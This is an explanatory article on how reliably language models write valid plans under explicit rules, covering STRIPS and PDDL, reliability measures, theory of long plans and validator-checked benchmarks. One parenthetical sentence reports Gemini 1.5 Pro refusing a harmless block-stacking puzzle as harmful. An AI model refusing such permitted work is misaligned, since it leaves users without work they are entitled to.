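# How reliably language models plan when every step must obey explicit rules

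## What a planning task with explicit rules is

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Delivery companies do this when they route parcels by truck and aircraft, and hospitals do it when they move patients between wards. Such tasks often have explicit rules, such as that a parcel can be unloaded from a truck only if it is on board, or that a patient who needs isolation cannot go into a shared room. A plan that breaks one of these rules fails at that step, even if the other steps are sensible.

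Computer scientists have long written special programs, called planners, for this work. In the 2020s people began to give the same problems to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The model writes a plan as it writes anything else, one word after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, so it can draft a plan, check it and correct it before giving a final version.

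A language model can state a rule correctly, apply it once, and still produce a plan with a step that breaks it. Measuring how often that happens requires exact definitions of a plan and a rule violation, which planning research has had since about 1970.

### States, actions and valid plans

The usual vocabulary comes from *STRIPS* (1970), in which Nilsson and Fikes described a robot problem-solving program at the Stanford Research Institute. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, written as a list of facts such as "block B is on the table" and "nothing lies on block C". An action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true in the current state for the rules to allow it, and *effects*, the facts it changes. Nilsson and Fikes split the effects into an add list (facts that become true) and a delete list (facts that stop being true). Facts on neither list stay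 the same.

An earlier system, written purely in logic, lacked that last convention, so it needed a separate axiom for everything an action left unchanged, for instance that a box stays put when the robot walks away from it. After every move, the program might then have to prove that the box was still there.

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions about planning, gives the definitions in set notation. The rules allow an action *a* in a state *s* if *s* contains all the action's preconditions, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The action then removes the facts in del(*a*) and adds those in add(*a*), which produces the state (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A *goal* is also a set of facts, and a state meets the goal if it contains all of them. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions, each allowed in the state where it is taken, that ends in a state that meets the goal.

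*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if every action is allowed when its turn comes, and valid only if it also reaches the goal. An executable plan can therefore stop short of the goal. A plan is not executable if it contains a step that the rules forbid in the state reached so far, which is called a *precondition violation*.

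Researchers mostly write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for an international planning competition. A domain file lists the kinds of fact and the actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a toy domain in which one robot arm rearranges blocks, the action of lifting a block off the table looks like this:

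```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (arm-empty))
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))))
```

The symbol ?x stands for any block. The arm may pick up the block if the arm is empty and the block is on the table and clear, meaning that nothing lies on it. Afterwards the arm holds the block, and the three facts marked "not" are no longer true. Blocksworld has three more actions. *Put-down* places the block the arm is holding on the table. *Stack* places the block the arm is holding on a clear block, which is then no longer clear. *Unstack* lifts a clear block off another block, which then becomes clear.

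### One puzzle and two plans

Take three blocks. C lies on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the arm is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

| Step | Action | Why the rules allow it | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear and the arm is empty | C in the arm, A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | The arm holds C | All three blocks on the table |
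| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and on the table, the arm is empty | B in the arm, A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The arm holds B and C is clear | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, the arm is empty | A in the arm, B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The arm holds A and B is clear | A on B, B on C |

Another plan reads just as well. The first step is to lift C off A and put it on the table, which frees A. The next is to pick up A and stack it on B, so that the top of the tower is in place. The last is to pick up B and stack it on C to complete the tower.

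To replay this plan, we write down the state after each action. Steps 1 and 2 are the same as before. Step 3 picks up A, which is clear by then, and step 4 stacks it on B. Now A is on B, B and C are on the table, A and C are clear, and the arm is empty. Step 5 is to pick up B, which requires the arm to be empty and B to be on the table and clear. The rules forbid this step because A is on B, so B is not clear. A *validator*, a program that replays plans in this way, would stop here and report that B is not clear.

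A check of the goal alone would miss this error. Suppose a program applied the effects of each action without checking its preconditions. Picking up B would remove it from the table, stacking it would put it on C, and A would still be listed as on B. The final list of facts would contain both parts of the goal, so the plan would pass, even though the list would also contain the contradiction that B is clear with A on top of it. Precondition violations accounted for 89% of the failed plans on solvable tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues collected from GPT-4o and three other non-reasoning models, which wrote complete plans without tools.

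The faulty plan is tempting because each half is valid from the starting state. Steps 1 to 4 get A onto B, and steps 5 and 6 get B onto C, since nothing lies on B at that point. The mistake appears only when the halves are joined. Reversing their order also fails, because the arm cannot lift C off A once B is on C. The puzzle is named after Gerald Sussman, who used it in the 1970s to show the weakness of planners that dealt with one part of a goal at a time. In the tutorial *Blocks World*, such a planner puts A on B first, has to take it off again, and needs ten actions to build the tower.

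### Four tasks that look alike

Someone could answer every separate question about this puzzle correctly and still write the faulty plan. They could say that the arm may not lift a block with another block on it, and that if A is on B, then B is not clear and the arm may not pick it up. They could also say that after the first four actions of the faulty plan, A is on B, and B and C are on the table. They could still write "then pick up B", because each question supplies either the state or the actions and points to what needs checking. A person or a model writing a plan has to work out the state unprompted and notice that the next action needs checking.

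It therefore helps to keep four tasks separate:

| Task | Example | What the question leaves to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a rule | When may the arm pick up a block? | The rule |
| Judging one action | A is on B and the arm is empty. May the arm pick up B? | One comparison between the rule and a given state |
| Predicting the result of a given plan | Where are the blocks after these four actions? | A new state after each action |
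| Producing a plan | How can the arm build the tower? | The actions, the state after each of them, and the check before each of them |

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. *Internalized Experience* (2026), a study of how models learn rules from training data, notes this about the tasks in the middle of the table: a model that picks out the allowed actions may still be unable to predict their effects. A model can also predict effects without showing that it knows which actions are allowed. In *PlanBench*, a widely used test suite for language models, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) ask for the state after a sequence of actions, but every sequence obeys the rules, so a model could get full marks without ever checking a precondition. Their separate test of plan verification is stricter because the model has to say whether a plan works and, if some action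 is forbidden, name the first such action and one of its unmet preconditions.

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these tasks on the same railway puzzles, in which a model lays track and a simulator then runs the cars. When tested without tools in November 2026, the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Terra correctly predicted how a given layout would run far more often than it built a working one.

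A model may produce a valid plan without working it out. The three-block tower is a textbook example, so a model may simply reproduce the six steps from its training text. Kokel and colleagues argue for testing the component skills separately partly because reaching a goal does not prove an ability to plan.

### What a test demands, and what help it gives

The same puzzle can be used to test *satisficing* planning, where any valid plan is correct, or *optimal* planning, where the plan must also have the fewest actions or, if actions are weighted, the lowest total weight. The ten-action plan in the tutorial is correct for satisficing planning but not for optimal planning. The minimum is six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes one action to lift the block and one to set it down. Valmeekam and colleagues show a similar case in which GPT-4, without tools, solved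 a small block puzzle in six actions when four were enough. The answer counted as a success because the test required only a valid plan.

Hard rules also differ from preferences, because a plan that breaks a hard rule is invalid, while one that ignores a preference is only worse. A traveller's spending limit is usually a hard rule, and a wish for a quiet hotel is usually a preference. PDDL has had a notation for preferences since 2006, but people seldom mark the difference in everyday requests, so a grader has to decide. A hard rule can also require a plan to be optimal. In the hardest puzzle set of Li and colleagues, the model may add only as many pieces of track as the best known solution uses, so an answer that uses one more is invalid even if the cars run correctly on it.

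The help a model receives matters at least as much. *Unaided* planning means planning without tools, code, search programs or feedback. A model allowed to write a program can search for the answer mechanically, which is easy for the tower because three blocks and one arm allow only 22 different states. A model that tries again after feedback on where its plan failed is also aided. Li and colleagues allow five attempts and show the model images of each failed run, so only the first attempt measures unaided planning.

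Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, the model reads a description and returns a complete plan. In the other, it acts step by step in a simulator. It may look up the current state before each action, but one forbidden action ends the run. They deliberately chose models without reasoning training and warn that reasoning models may behave differently. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it, when, and with what help.

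### What reliability means

Reliability here means how often the whole plan is valid, and whether repeated runs agree. A grader who marked the faulty plan step by step, treating each earlier step as done, would find five of its six steps correct, a *step accuracy* of 83%. The same plan counts as a failure under *whole-plan accuracy*, the share of plans that meet every requirement. The gap between the two measures tends to grow as plans get longer, because there are more chances to fail.

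Repeated runs matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a valid plan on one run and an invalid one on the next. An average score doesn't show this variation. A system that solves the same half of a set of puzzles every time and one that has an even chance on every puzzle both average 50%. Over ten runs, the first solves half the puzzles every time, while the second solves nearly all of them at least once but only about one in a thousand on all ten runs.

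Researchers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k for the share that it solves in all k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats success on every run as the direct measure of reliability. The two measures can differ widely in current systems. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 business tasks in a sandbox, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of them at least once and 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate (58.31%) but second by the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs (46.89%). These models were operating software rather than planning unaided, so the results show how large the difference can be but provide little evidence about how reliably models plan block towers.

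This comparison is needed even when the total score is stable. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Terra three times on the same 180 puzzles, its first-attempt score moved by at most 2.7 percentage points, but it may have solved a different set of puzzles each time.

Repeated runs can agree perfectly and all be wrong, as when ten runs all try to lift B with A still on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over tasks. A task with five successes in ten runs scores 0, one with nine scores 0.64, and one with ten scores 1. A task with no successes also scores 1, because the system fails it every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, therefore separates cases where all runs give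 the right answer from cases where they all give the same wrong one.

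## What theory predicts about long plans

The simplest theory of long plans assumes that a language model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

The *horizon* is the number of steps a system can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). Some values, rounded to whole steps:

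| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 95% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 | 100 |

The horizon at 95% success is always about 13.5 times shorter than the one at 50%. A model with a 69-step horizon at 50% success can therefore manage only five steps at 95%.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of argument in a 2023 debate to claim that models writing one word at a time are doomed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a single-step test, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

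### Where the formula goes wrong

In practice, accuracy varies from step to step. In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the probability that a whole chain succeeds as a product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where each factor is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. This product is exact even if the steps differ in accuracy or depend on one another.

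A single hard step can greatly reduce a plan's chance of success. If a plan has 99 steps at 99.9% accuracy and one at 50%, the average accuracy is 99.4%. The simple formula predicts 55% success from that average, but the true figure is 45%. The faulty block plan similarly had five easy steps and one hard step, which required noticing that B was no longer clear.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and has 98% step accuracy on the rest. With 100-step plans, it succeeds on all of the easy half and 13% of the hard half, or 57% overall. The formula predicts only 37%, because it uses the average step accuracy of 99%. Overall success never drops below 50% however long the plans get, although the formula gives a 50% horizon of 69 steps.

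Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning training erred more often when their own earlier errors were in the text, while the reasoning models they tested did not. This effect lowers measured step accuracy. It does not lower whole-plan accuracy if the first error makes the plan invalid, because whole-plan accuracy is then the product of each step's accuracy given that all earlier steps were correct.

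The assumption that matters most is that the model never corrects itself. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analyse what happens without it. Let ε be the chance that a correct state turns wrong at the next step, and *c* the chance that a wrong state turns right again. If *s*ₙ is the probability of being right after *n* steps, then

*s*ₙ = (1 − ε) *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c* (1 − *s*ₙ₋₁).

Over many steps, the probability of success settles at *c*/(*c* + ε), where *c* is the chance of recovery per step and ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, it falls to zero if there is no recovery, but levels off at 90% if the chance of recovery is 9% and at 95% if it is 19%. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery happens by luck and is much rarer than error. That is reasonable for a model that writes one answer without reviewing it, but not for a reasoning model that checks its draft.

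Later steps in a plan can undo a legal but unhelpful step, as in the ten-action solution to the block puzzle. But a step that violates a precondition breaks the rules even if later steps reverse its effects, so the model has to find and replace it before giving its final plan. If the model catches nine in ten of its wrong steps and redoes them with its usual accuracy, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.1%, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to nearly 690. The gain will be much smaller if the model overlooks the same fact when checking as when planning.

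### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions. The network produces one word after the last layer, then repeats the process for the next word. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model performs the same number of consecutive operations before its next word whether the question involves five actions or five thousand. That looks like a problem for planning, where each state depends on the one before.

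A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, such a transformer cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a device that moves between a limited number of states as it reads symbols. Under the same conjectures, it also cannot always tell whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another.

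Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a smaller task, composing two facts. A prompt lists the mothers of *n* people and the professions of *n* people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. In their proof, Grace knows the mothers and Faye knows the professions, and both can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye does not know whose profession matters, so she must send the whole list, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* bits. A single attention layer can pass on only *H*(*d* + 1)*b* bits, where *H* is the number of attention units working in parallel, *d* is the size of each unit's output and *b* is the number of bits per value. If the list needs more bits than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

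Writing out intermediate steps removes much of this limit. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", it only has to look up Helen. Each written word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text serves as memory and the number of consecutive operations grows with its length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this adds, for a slightly idealised transformer:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can do |
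|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, and probably still not route-finding |
| Proportional to *n* | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| Proportional to *n*² | Decide whether a route exists between two points |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

Replaying a plan requires less than the general results suggest. STRIPS rules allow a shortcut that avoids written steps, even though Blocksworld with a fixed set of blocks is a finite-state machine and might seem to need them. Whether block B is clear depends only on the last action that cleared or covered it, and a transformer can in principle use attention to find that action directly. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Núñez-Molina and colleagues that a restricted kind of transformer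 can represent a check of STRIPS plans.

Sarrof and colleagues then proved that, in an idealised model of training, a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones if every effect of an action changes something. Blocksworld meets this condition, so counting is enough to check a plan. For example, B starts clear, so its count starts at one. Each action that covers or lifts B subtracts one, and each action that clears it adds one. In the faulty plan, stacking A on B brings the count to zero, so the later attempt to pick up B is illegal.

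Counting fails when an action may repeat an effect that already holds, such as adding a red ball to a bag that already contains one. For some domains that allow this, the theory predicts that training on short plans will not carry over to long ones. To test the predictions, Sarrof and colleagues used small networks with the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They trained the networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. The networks judged the plans without writing out any reasoning.

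One test used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours. When the rules had one action per light, with effects that depended on which lights were on, the networks did no better than chance on the longer plans. They were perfect when the rules instead listed a separate action for every combination of lights. Since the puzzle was the same both times, whether a network learns to check the rules can depend on how they are written.

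In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved comparable theorems about finding a plan. They studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up and tries another. They gave computer-checked proofs that a two-layer transformer can carry out the whole search if it writes down every move. A one-layer network would have to be far wider. With three or more layers, the network can also look ahead before choosing a branch, and each extra layer roughly doubles the distance, from two moves with three layers to 129 with ten. They also proved that a two-layer network can learn the search from suitably chosen examples and apply it to new graphs.

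In their setting, however, the prompt lists every link in the graph. Planning problems rarely provide such a list. A problem with ten blocks and one arm has about 105 million possible states, and a planner has to work out the relevant ones from the rules.

### Whether predicting the next word teaches planning

A network may never learn a method that it is able to represent. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word from the correct words before it rather than from its own guesses. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can keep the model from learning the one decision on which a plan depends.

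Bachmann and Nagarajan used a star-shaped graph with several arms leading out from a centre. The model has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Its only choice is which arm to take, because every later point has a single onward link. During training, the model is given the correct previous point, so it can predict the next by following that link. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model uses this shortcut for all the later points, it can learn how to choose an arm only from predicting the first point after the centre.

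The results fitted this account. Networks trained on 200,000 examples learned those examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as chance, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. The same kinds of networks could learn the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, because there is only one way to go at each step. This failure differs from compounding errors because it occurs at the first step and affects very short plans as much as long ones.

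In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 without tools and found signs of another shortcut. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication examples, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Its correct answers tended to involve partial calculations that were common in the training data. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models were matching familiar fragments instead of applying a general method. However, the evidence about the training data is correlational, and they could not examine the models' internal workings.

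Frydenlund (2025) replied to the star-graph argument in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showing that small transformers can learn the task with standard next-word training after minor changes, such as hiding some of the earlier points during training. Hiding points makes the model work out several links at once, which gives it practice on smaller versions of the real problem. The method still had trouble with larger graphs.

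In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary next-word training with training that also required the model to predict one further word. On star-shaped graphs with two arms, next-word training stayed at 50% accuracy, while training with the extra word reached 100% with half a million examples. They also tested branching trees, where every step requires a choice and the shortcut doesn't help. On these trees, next-word training began to work too, though usually less well than training with the extra word.

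Small transformers in *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) learned to plan three steps ahead without writing anything down, but their performance fell quickly with more steps or more branches. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the original argument to simpler tasks and predicts that next-word training will need much more data, not that it must fail.

These results support a narrower claim than the original, that next-word training can make looking ahead hard to learn. This claim applies mainly to models that must name the first step immediately. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that their task requires a hidden chain of thought, the reversed path, before the first word of the answer. A reasoning model can write that path down, starting from the goal, and then give the plan in the right order. Developers also train such models partly by rewarding correct final answers, and the Clever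 Hans cheat earns no reward if it leads down the wrong arm.

### How hard planning is for any program

Part of the difficulty lies in planning itself. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a valid plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Because the planning problem is complete for this class, a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

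Planning is hard because a short description can define a huge number of states. With *m* facts there can be 2ᵐ states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through all of them. For example, a puzzle that works like a 20-digit binary counter has rules that fit on a page, but getting from all zeros to all ones takes 1,048,575 actions.

Replaying a given plan is easy by comparison, since a plan twice as long takes about twice the work. A person with a validator can therefore check a plan they could never have found. But a replay shows only whether that plan works, not whether a shorter one exists or, if the plan fails, whether the problem has any solution.

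Bylander's result concerns the hardest problems that STRIPS can express, and many familiar ones are much easier. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always gives a valid plan, with at most four actions per block. But Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably does not exist. A Blocksworld test can therefore be much harder if it requires optimal planning rather than satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan.

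These limits give no reason to expect language models to do worse than conventional planners. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If PSPACE contains harder problems, as nearly everyone believes, then neither such a transformer nor a conventional planner that runs in polynomial time can decide every STRIPS problem.

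### From theorems to a particular model

The impossibility results apply at sizes that ordinary tasks seldom reach. A layer with 32 attention units, outputs of size 128 and 16-bit values can pass on 66,048 bits, so Peng and colleagues' theorem rules out reliable composition only when the prompt lists more than about 5,300 mothers and as many professions. Adding layers weakens the bound, and large language models have dozens of them. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for networks of several layers without relying on any conjecture, but for two layers of roughly the size just described, it takes effect only when the list has at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ entries. The results based on TC⁰, complexity results of the kind Peng and colleagues call "mere warnings", imply that a fixed network fails on some long enough input but don't show how long that input is.

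An upper bound on plan length rules out longer plans, but it doesn't predict how far below the bound a model will fail. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a bound of 89 steps for a 32-layer transformer on Blocksworld with four blocks, then reports an observed maximum of 1.4 to 1.8 steps. The positive theorems prove that suitable network settings exist, or that a small network can find them with the right training data, but they don't establish what a commercial model has learned from its own training.

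The compounding formula applies to plans of ordinary size, but it requires the model's accuracy per step, which can't be derived from theory. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and the simple assumptions hold, a hospital plan with 15 bed moves will be valid 86% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per move, it will be valid 98.5% of the time. Finding out which figure is closer for a given model requires collecting many such plans from it and replaying them.

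## Formal planning problems checked by a validator

Since 2022, researchers have collected thousands of plans from language models and run them through validators. They mostly use artificial problems, such as stacking blocks into towers, because a program can then determine exactly whether each step is allowed.

### How the test works

A test of this kind starts with a PDDL domain file. A generator program then creates problems for that domain by randomly choosing objects, a starting state and a goal. Using newly generated problems reduces the risk of *data contamination*, in which a model's training text already contained the test problems and their solutions.

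Next, the model receives the rules and the problem, either as PDDL files or in English. For *PlanBench*, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote an English template for every kind of fact and action, so that a program could translate between PDDL and English. Their Blocksworld prompt lists the four actions and their rules, shows one solved problem, describes a new one and leaves the model to write the plan, one action per line.

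A parser turns the model's answer back into PDDL actions. This step can lower a score for reasons unrelated to planning, because PlanBench counts an answer as wrong if the parser cannot find a plan in it. A validator then replays the plan from the starting state. Many studies use VAL, the validator of the international planning competition. Researchers often run conventional planners on the same problems, which shows how hard the problems are for programs built to solve them.

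### The claim that language models cannot plan

PlanBench's main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In 2023 GPT-4, working without tools, wrote valid plans for 206 of them, or 34%. People who tried Blocksworld problems did much better. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 averaged about 12% across several domains.

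Changes to the prompt helped little. GPT-4 scored 36% after seeing an example that spelled out the state before and after every action, and only 13% to 18% when the rules were written in PDDL instead of English. Many of its plans missed the goal even when the validator ignored all preconditions and never deleted a fact, so precondition violations were not its only errors.

The most influential result came from *obfuscation*, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem and leaves its structure unchanged. In one version, called Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking becomes "overcome", and a clear block has the property "province". A conventional planner treats the two versions as the same problem. GPT-4 solved 4% of the problems with misleading words and 2% with random strings. Even when the prompt explained what each word stood for, it reached only 10%. (Gemini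 1.5 Pro refused to answer at all, on the grounds that a response would be harmful.)

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, concluded that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. They argued that a model retrieves something close to plans it has seen, which is why its performance collapses when the names of actions and objects change. They also argued that many reports of successful planning concerned things like wedding plans, which nobody intended to carry out step by step. They proposed that models suggest plans and that separate programs check them.

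They also argued that a system cannot be reasoning if it takes the same time to produce its next word however hard the question is. This argument is much weaker when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

OpenAI released such a model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it without tools (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). It solved 97.8% of the 600 block problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of a new version with random strings.

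Its accuracy fell to 23.6% on 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. A constant error rate per step cannot explain so large a fall. Even if every plan for the small problems had been only two steps long, the step accuracy implied by 97.8% success would make 64% of 40-step plans valid. The model must have become less accurate per step as the problems grew, or reached a limit on the length of its reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had imposed such a limit.

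The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 small problems in about a quarter of a second each. The o1-preview model took 40 seconds on each and cost $42 per hundred problems. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* still reported limited success across a wider set of domains. The best models in that study, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on, each solved 63.4% of the problems and struggled in the more complex domains.

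### Competition problems

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test. Their results now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in total. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

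Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The three conventional planners were LAMA, which is a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Valid plans of any length counted.

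| Domain (45 problems each) | Three planners | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rebuild towers | 26–29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children with allergies | 18–31 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 10–21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
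| Rovers: coordinate planetary vehicles | 28–34 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes through a grid | 17–22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15–38 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 32–33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 204–234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners. GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA. Language models had improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from April 2025, solved 20. These scores show that models trained to reason can produce valid plans unaided, contrary to the claim that language models can't.

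The models also wrote longer valid plans than expected from simple forecasts, including several of more than 200 steps and one of 1,729 steps, which GPT-5 wrote in the lift domain. With 99% accuracy per step and no corrections, a 1,729-step plan would succeed about three times in a hundred million. But much of the length of these plans comes from repetition. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table first, which requires almost no search.

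The lead over the best planner is small. Based on the domain scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu had different outcomes on at least 79 problems. The model solved 45 of these and the planner solved the other 34. If coin tosses had decided those 79, one side would have led by 11 or more about a quarter of the time. The planners also have different strengths, so running all three and keeping any valid plan would have solved at least 253 problems.

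The total is also a poor guide to how a model will do in a new domain, because results differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems, which no planner did, but only 16 of the 45 Rovers problems, where the planners solved 28 to 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where plans repeat a pattern of actions. Repetition is not the whole explanation, since plans for the lift problems are repetitive too, yet Gemini failed on nine that every planner solved.

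### Names and familiar puzzles

GPT-5 solved 205 problems with the original names but only 152 when all names were replaced with random strings, and it solved fewer in every domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by only 14, and it solved four more Transport problems than before. Each model had one attempt per problem, so differences of a few problems may be chance.

In *PlanBench*, obfuscation reduced scores almost to zero, which suggested that models depended on familiar words. The newer results show a smaller dependence that varies by model. Models may still benefit from familiarity with the puzzles, because they may recognise a domain from its structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, but it never identified the other four domains.

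Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven problems in the domains it recognised and seven in those it did not. If its score had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost more in the unrecognised ones. In those four domains, it solved 134 of 180 obfuscated problems, against 112 to 142 for the planners. This is good evidence that the model can work from unfamiliar rules, although training on similar problems may have helped it in ways its written reasoning does not show.

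Weaker models depend more on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 block problems five times, scrambling more of the names each time. It solved 27 problems with ordinary names and 16 with every name scrambled. The problems were otherwise identical, so the names account for the drop, though 40 problems are too few to measure its size precisely. The model wrote more malformed and forbidden actions but never declined to answer.

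### Equal scores without equal guarantees

A conventional planner builds its plan by applying the rules, so unless the program has a bug, it returns only valid plans. If it runs out of time or memory, it returns nothing. Researchers call a method *sound* if all its plans are valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model is neither. They ran every answer through the validator VAL and discarded the invalid plans.

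The scores of 245 and 234 therefore mean different things to someone without a validator. Every plan from Scorpion Maidu can be used as it stands. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and its score treats an invalid plan the same as no plan. An invalid plan may look just like a valid one, so a person who trusted every answer could have acted on as many as 115 bad plans, including up to 29 in Rovers.

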